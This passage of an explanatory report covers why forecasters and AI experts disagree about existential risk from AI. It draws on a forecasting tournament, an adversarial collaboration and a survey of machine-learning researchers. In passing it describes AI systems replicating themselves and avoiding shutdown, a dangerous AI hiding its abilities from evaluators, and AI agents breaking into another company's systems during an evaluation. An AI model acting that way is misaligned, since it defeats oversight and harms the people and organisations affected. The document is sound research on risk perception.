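Participants barely persuaded each other. The experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half, from 5.5 to 2.62 percentage points.

In log-odds, the gap fell only 18%, from 2.54 to 2.09. Both groups lowered their estimates, and the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs further. If each group had persuaded the other, the superforecasters' estimates would have risen.

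Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have responded to the arguments or to news about AI safety during those months. He put little weight on the narrowing. It is statistically significant if each forecast is treated as independent, but people who have been debating for weeks do not make independent forecasts.

In some debates, participants never discussed the evidence. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion. In other debates, participants revised their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. This superforecaster would have preferred to spend the time on a few central questions,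 such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The final AI medians still cover 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so they appear to include the last answers of people who had dropped out. This makes the medians more representative, but it means some "final" estimates came from people who had missed the later debates. Karger thought the dropouts were a serious problem for measuring persuasion but a minor one for the overall estimates.

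### What went with a high estimate

Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the correlations as high. These correlations are the tournament's best evidence that something more general than knowledge of AI affects people's estimates of AI risk.

Temperament could explain why people worried about AI also gave higher estimates for other risks, but Karger offered Rodriguez and Harris two other explanations. People may have different beliefs about how fragile the world is, and those beliefs could be reasonable. Or they may think that advanced AI would make engineered diseases or nuclear war more likely, in which case a high estimate for AI should raise their estimates for those risks too. The second explanation can't account for asteroids, which people worried about AI also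 rated as more dangerous. Karger said the data could not show whether these people were too pessimistic or were justified in believing that the risks are connected.

The organisers found that the third of participants most concerned about AI and the third least concerned made surprisingly similar forecasts on the short-run questions. Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. This fits their suggestion about distant feedback, but forecasters who honestly expect AI progress to speed up after 2030 would produce the same pattern.

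Hadshar reports that participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 3% for AI catastrophe, a quarter of the median for all AI experts.

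The link between this skill and low estimates could have arisen without open-mindedness, even though the skill seems to require understanding how other people think. People often assume that others share their views. Since most participants gave low estimates, anyone who did the same and made that assumption would have done well, while someone who thought the risk was 30% and made the same assumption would have done badly. Karger and colleagues did find that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

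The superforecasters also had the advantage of belonging to a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They predicted superforecasters' answers better than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

Besides having closer ties to effective altruism, the experts had spent more time on the subject. In a survey, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters said they had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year. These differences are consistent with social ties or study raising people's estimates, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. A better test would compare AI experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup with those who hadn't, though with about 30 AI experts, it could detect only a very large difference.

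A literature search found no analysis that compared participants' estimates with their age, sex or scores on any test of personality, open-mindedness or cognitive reflection. Karger said only that the experts may have been younger than people would expect. The organisers already have everyone's forecasts, so they could still look for a relationship by sending the participants a questionnaire.

One reader of the institute's announcement suggested using the Big Five personality traits. The reader argued that it is unusual for a busy researcher to join a months-long tournament on existential risk, so the experts who joined and stayed were probably unusually open to strange ideas. The reader also guessed that the people most worried about AI were higher in neuroticism and saw the world as a dangerous place, and that both would affect forecasts for 2100 more than forecasts for 2024.

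Nobody has tested either guess. If openness kept experts in the tournament and also raised their estimates, the experts who dropped out should have given lower first-stage estimates than those who stayed. The institute could check this with existing data. The guess about neuroticism fits the finding that individuals who feared AI also feared asteroids. It explains the gap between the groups less well, since experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same median estimate for asteroids and other non-human causes.

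### Accuracy by 2025

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

AI improved much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

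| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four, though they too thought each result was unlikely. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. The experts' better record is a good reason to prefer their forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to prefer their estimates of extinction,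 because the groups disagreed more about the effects of advanced AI than about when it would arrive.

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

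The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The AI experts may have known more about the subject, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field's technology, and those in AI happened to be right. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

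The typical participant still failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was slightly better than predicting no change but did not beat extending the trend.

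### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The 2025 analysis also examined whether people with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, which the tournament was partly designed to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero for every long-run risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy in these data is therefore no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

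A correlation close to zero in a sample of this size does not rule out a weak relationship. With all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.10, the test would come out non-significant about three times out of four. The true correlation would have to be about 0.21 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

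These figures assume that everyone answered enough short-run questions to get a reliable score, but many experts dropped out and most people did not answer every question. With 100 usable scores, the threshold would rise to 0.20, and the analysis would usually miss weaker correlations. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a true correlation would have to be about 0.30 among the superforecasters alone and about 0.49 among 30 AI experts.

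Luck also affects accuracy scores, especially when they are based on only a few dozen questions. If luck caused half the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.20 between skill and estimates of risk would appear as about 0.14 (0.20 × √0.5).

The result is evidence against a strong relationship. If the best forecasters were nearly all unworried about AI, or nearly all worried, that would probably have shown up in a sample of this size. The result cannot rule out a correlation as small as the 0.10 between open-mindedness and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

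Another reason to expect a correlation near zero is that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar short-run forecasts. They were bound to get similar scores, which can't show which side is right. In 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the early results would probably be muddled for this reason.

The questions that resolve in 2030 may show more clearly which group is more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

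### Criticisms and replies

#### Recruitment

Critics have argued that the institute drew too many of its experts from the effective altruism movement, and that the experts' medians therefore partly measure the movement's views. Karger accepted much of this criticism in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris and said a future study should sample experts from a clearly defined population.

But Karger also pointed out that the estimates were similar to those in earlier surveys of experts, and that recruitment could have biased the results in other ways. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours on the tournament. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the risks were not serious, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

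A reader of the institute's announcement noticed that the nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction was 5.5 times Ord's estimate for nuclear existential catastrophe, even though Ord's definition is broader and should give a higher figure. Ord's book is influential in effective altruism, so the experts were not simply repeating the movement's best-known numbers, at least on nuclear war.

#### Anchoring

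Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, and four of them were exactly 5%. The AI experts' first median forecast for extinction was 6%, close enough to make anchoring plausible.

The superforecasters could see the same material and started at 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if experts were more susceptible to it. Anchoring could also have held estimates down. One participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated the 10% in Ord's book as the highest estimate they could respectably give.

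Another participant said that about an eighth of their group had copied the method of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps towards disaster. This participant suspected that people tend to choose middling probabilities for steps they can't picture clearly. Six steps at 60% each give 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%, so the method can produce an answer near 5% even if nobody copied Carlsmith's own estimate.

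Anchoring may also explain why members of the public gave far lower estimates in odds than in percentages. In that survey, several hundred people first gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. The organisers then asked the same people for odds, showing them eight to ten known probabilities of unlikely events, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. When the organisers removed the lowest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

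Many members of the public therefore seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number from the scale they were shown. When Karger described these results in 2024, the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Their estimates of 0.38% and 3% could be too high for the same reason, and the gap between them could partly reflect how comfortable each group is with very small numbers.

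#### Effort

Participants put in very different amounts of work. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for comments that they forgot their own reasoning. Another said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Some participants reported seeing answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability of an event happening by 2030 than by 2050.

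Karger read many of the discussions as they happened, and told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Karger replied to the critics that participants in earlier studies of these risks had put in even less effort, and that a follow-up with 22 people who engaged more closely also failed to produce agreement. Poor discussion may still explain why some people didn't change their minds, but more discussion was evidently not enough to make the groups agree.

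#### Knowledge of AI

The superforecasters may have known too little about AI. One who was more worried than most said that many of the others saw recent progress as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and could not get them to look closely enough at the evidence to understand the disagreement. The accuracy results support this criticism, since superforecasters gave all four AI outcomes lower probabilities than experts did. Everyone had also stopped updating by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the superforecasters made their estimates when AI progress was easier to dismiss as hype.

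Another participant, who was less worried about AI, made the same complaint about the other side, saying that most of the people concerned about AI had only a shallow understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticisms of their position.

Defenders of the superforecasters reply that forecasting extinction takes more than knowing how to build AI. To kill everyone, AI would have to win some kind of conflict with humanity, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of wars, weapons or how governments respond to threats. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions, so they may be better at judging how such a conflict would go.

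However, a good forecasting record doesn't always go with a low estimate. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement named several forecasters who had done especially well in a 2023 contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, and said they gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader, who agreed with these forecasters, admitted that the sample was small and that people who already shared their view were more likely to notice the pattern.

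## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and the concerned

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

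Participants gave probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100, so the project provides direct evidence of their risk estimates. Its evidence on worldview and personality is much weaker because nobody took a psychological test.

### Who took part and how far they moved

All 11 skeptics had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and their explanations had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Several of them had good records on short-run forecasts.

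Choosing people this way guaranteed a disagreement but made it harder to explain. The skeptics were mostly superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the organisers found them largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. Any difference between the groups could come from forecasting experience, profession or social circle, and 22 people are too few to separate these effects.

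The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side. In these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

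| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, about a fifth, but in log-odds it fell by only 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The debate seems to have contributed little to this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something likely to have come up in the discussions, the rate at which other species have died out since humans arose. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's estimate rose only because the original figure contained a typing error.

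The medians don't show how much participants disagreed within each group. By the end, the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant almost agreed, at 2% and 2.4%. The least worried skeptic's estimate was one in a million. In log-odds, the skeptics' estimates spanned 9.9 units, nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians.

### Whether they understood each other

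Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, and different worldviews that go beyond AI. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested the first explanation, since many participants had not spent long on the arguments about AI.

At the end of the 2023 project, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar answers. Both wrote that the skeptics' case rests on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence. Both wrote that the concerned group's case rests on the speed of AI progress, the unsolved problem of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and the incentives for companies to be careless. The main difference was that the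 skeptics were much more likely than the concerned group to list the need for caution about unlikely disasters as a strong argument for concern.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why the opponent finds them convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

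Small changes of mind are common in projects like this. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations on other subjects whether they had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually had the results of a joint study to consider, whereas the participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the figures exclude people whose collaborations broke down.

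### Questions that will resolve by 2030

If the groups disagreed about the risk by 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years, the outcomes of a few well-chosen events should bring their forecasts closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. For each one, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened.

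A good crux has to be reasonably likely to go either way, and the answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a measure called value of information. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a probability p, the crux a probability c, and catastrophe a probability of q₁ if the crux happens and q₀ if it doesn't. Then:

value of information = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

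D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one. The team's example is a person who puts catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Their estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104. Learning for certain whether catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500 to the same person, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. (The team used logarithms to base 10, which gives the same percentage.)

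Few of the cruxes did better than that. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each individual, the median was 5.3% of the maximum among the concerned and 9.5% among the skeptics. The table shows the median answers for some of the more revealing questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
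|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
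| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The question that would most reduce the groups' disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. The team ranked all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant by how much the question would reduce their disagreement, and Blake and Yael were the middle pair.

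1. Blake, a skeptic, put existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.
2. Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The team's combined figure, an average calculated from the odds, was 22%.
3. If METR reports the finding, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30.3 points.
4. If it doesn't, Blake stays at about 0.20% and Yael falls to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.
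5. Weighting the two outcomes by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before. On the team's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

So the expected agreement comes mostly from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if nothing alarming happens. It also depends on the pair disagreeing about how likely the finding is. By Yael's probabilities, the expected estimate afterwards is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, the same as the starting estimate. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, which limits how much any single question can be expected to close a gap.

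The skeptics' low starting point also limited how much they could expect their forecasts to change. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%. The small expected changes are therefore partly due to arithmetic and don't prove that the skeptics were stubborn.

Several much-discussed questions did not matter to the median person in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

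Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would not change their estimate. On the team's measure, this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' opinions as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply planning to agree with their peers. Either way, a forecaster's estimate partly depends on whose judgement they trust.

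The individual figures are unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering two escalating disasters caused by AI, their median probability of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. Their median was 17% when they spent an hour on nearly the same question. One of them gave 90% and another gave 6%.

They also disagreed about what the METR finding would mean. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that people would run such a test openly only if the AI was safe, and that a truly dangerous AI would hide its abilities or would already have used them. Others would raise their estimates by up to 20 percentage points.

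In August 2026, METR published an investigation into AI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The skeptics had said they wanted to see this kind of real-world behaviour before worrying more. But the crux requires evaluators to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, and a single break-in doesn't establish that.

The question about the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics has a clearer answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that AI agents had found. The skeptics had thought such a solution twice as likely as the concerned group had, so they were closer to the truth on this question, although the tournament's experts had predicted AI progress better than its superforecasters had. By their own account, neither group should now change its estimate of risk much.

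### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, a fall of at least half in the human population, and a drop in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 in the world's middle-ranking country, which scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022. The concerned group's median probability that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%.

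| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Between the first row and the last, the outcome gets broader and the period gets longer. Measured by ratio, most of the narrowing comes from the broader outcome, which reduces the ratio from 167 to 4.6 before the date changes. Measured in percentage points, the broader outcome widens the gap, and only the longer period narrows it. So the groups disagree about whether a disaster would be complete as well as about timing, despite their near-agreement in the last row.

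The two groups disagreed most about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 without anyone intending it to. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would kill everyone deliberately and 3% that it would do so by accident, while the skeptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being, at 4% against 2%. A general tendency to expect the worst among the concerned group would not produce this pattern.

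The groups also spread the risk differently over time. The concerned group's median estimates for one of the bad outcomes were 3% between 2100 and 2200 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, while the skeptics' were 12% and 20%. (The skeptics' medians for these two periods and the one before 2100 add up to 39.6%, more than their overall 30%, because medians for separate questions don't have to sum to the overall median.) Many of the concerned participants apparently thought that if humanity got through this century, it would have solved the problem.

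Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the skeptics expected a long delay before serious harm. They argued that some important tasks would still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses and governments would be slow to adopt the technology. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use was 20.4%, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Three of the 11 skeptics thought AI would never displace humans as the main force deciding the future.

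A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out a weakness in that question. It is unclear whether AI has displaced humans if people choose to follow AI advisers that represent their interests, or if they gradually turn themselves into something artificial. The reader also considered extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction and thought the focus on extinction could be misleading.

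Participants also disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, while the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant saw growth as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Another saw it as a sign that people had learned to control AI, and would put the risk at only 1% if it happened. So the two groups were not each united by a single theory of how AI would affect the world.

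### Slow change, extinct species and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues came to think that the two groups disagreed partly about the world in general. The skeptics expected slow change and distrusted theories that nobody had tested against reality. The concerned group thought AI would be so different from earlier technologies that past rates of change were a poor guide, and pointed instead to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents.

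Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The skeptics thought a sudden catastrophe would be unprecedented because they saw AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, while the concerned group compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species and thought humanity's survival would be surprising.

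The two groups also disagreed about arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, while three skeptics named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their biggest disagreement with the other side. Moderate differences about each step can produce final estimates that differ more than fivefold. If a catastrophe requires six events, someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%, while someone who gives each a 60% chance gets 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%.

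Moderate doubts can't explain the whole gap, however. With six steps, a person would reach the concerned group's 20% by giving each step a probability of about 76%, and the skeptics' 0.12% by giving each about 33%. The skeptics must have thought that some steps were unlikely, or that the argument had many more than six steps. At 60% per step, it would take about 13 steps to reach 0.12%.

One of the concerned group's replies was that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events can also produce a high estimate of catastrophe. A participant under the alias Teshi called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success", because it assumes survival unless a series of things goes wrong. Teshi and many others in the concerned group used "default-failure", which assumes disaster unless a series of things goes right. If survival requires six successes with an 80% chance each, humanity has a 26% chance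 of surviving and a 74% chance of catastrophe. Both approaches use the same multiplication, so people have to decide first which outcome to treat as the default.

Another objection is that harm may come by several routes. If there were four independent routes to catastrophe, each requiring six steps with a 60% chance apiece, the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁴ ≈ 17%. But real routes would share some steps. For example, none of them could lead to catastrophe if nobody builds a sufficiently capable AI. The chance in this example would therefore be between 5% and 17%, depending on how much the routes have in common.

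The number of steps also depends partly on how someone describes the story. A person who divides it into 12 steps instead of six, and still gives each one 80%, gets 7% instead of 26%. Dividing an outcome into several routes can raise the estimate, as it did when Tetlock's experts considered the break-up of Canada. It is therefore reasonable to distrust detailed arguments, but doing so doesn't always favour a low estimate.

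Some in the concerned group denied that their argument was long. One summarised it as people trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, making progress, and not knowing how to control what it would want. Some also accepted part of the skeptics' criticism. A concerned participant under the alias Stella said one of the skeptics' best points was that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" have often been wrong.

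This difference is the project's closest link to cognitive style. People who rely on one general theory resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs, and those who prefer to use many past cases resemble his foxes. But Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the difference from discussions about AI among people they had chosen for their views on AI. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe unconvincing has a reason to criticise the type of argument it uses, and may accept equally long arguments about something else. The team leaves for further research whether the difference extends to other subjects and whether trust in such arguments is related to forecasting accuracy. A better test would be to have people judge arguments of different lengths on unrelated subjects before asking them about AI.

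### Conscientiousness and openness

Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that the skeptics were more conscientious, based partly on the time the skeptics spent on each question. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience, but nobody tested either idea.

The difference in hours has other possible explanations. The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour for up to ten, so both 80 and 31 hours over eight weeks were within the requested range. They also gave the skeptics extra reading and sessions with experts. The concerned participants included AI safety researchers, and may have had less time to spare in the weeks after GPT-4 came out.

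Even a real difference in conscientiousness might have little to do with AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and time spent on questions was one of the better predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, so people who earn that title are likely to be diligent whatever they think of AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare worried superforecasters with unworried ones.

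If the organisers had given everyone a personality test, they could have reliably detected only a very large difference between the groups. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is roughly 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. With 11 people in each group, that is 2.8 × √(2/11) ≈ 1.2, well above the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large.

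## Familiarity with safety arguments among AI experts

By the end of the 2023 project, both sides could list each other's best arguments. Most AI experts have never spent two months on the subject, and some may reject the case for catastrophe without having come across it. Severin Field studied this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in January 2025. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses.

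Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Despite the paper's title, Field did not ask anyone for a probability, so the answers can't show whether familiarity is linked to p(doom). For example, someone who puts the risk at 5% might agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" because they think campaigners put it at 50%, while someone who puts it at 1% might still agree that researchers should be concerned.

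For each statement, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in three occupational groups. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
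| Some AIs, now or in future, may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
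| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

### Tools and agents

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The first group thinks that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The second group expects AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thinks researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

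The correlations in the paper's appendix are in the direction Field describes. People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to say that the risks are overstated (a correlation of 0.33), that people can always turn AI off (0.23) and that future AIs will be mere tools (0.22). They were less likely to expect self-preservation drives (−0.29) or to think that researchers should be concerned (−0.24). These correlations are all fairly weak, each accounting for between 5% and 11% of the variation.

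Correlated answers also don't show that experts fall into two camps, because the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views. At least 20% of respondents must have held both views, since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them.

The occupational groups also differ little on the belief that seems most central to the agent view. Safety researchers rated the emergence of self-preservation drives 3.71 on average, and academics rated it 3.35. The two groups differed much more on whether people could turn off a misbehaving AI, with averages of 1.29 for safety researchers and 2.93 for academics. So an academic who expects AI to resist being switched off may expect that resistance to fail.

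When asked when people should build AGI, 23% of respondents said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually and 7% never. Those who answered "soon" gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn AI off, while those who answered "never" gave 1.8. Only about six people answered "never", and the percentages for each occupation imply that none of them was a safety researcher.

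Field compares the two worldviews to machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which is open to reasoning about very advanced systems through thought experiments. This distinction is close to a difference in cognitive style, and it resembles the disagreement over long arguments in the 2023 project. But Field measured opinions about AI and did not test how people reason about anything else.

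### The sample

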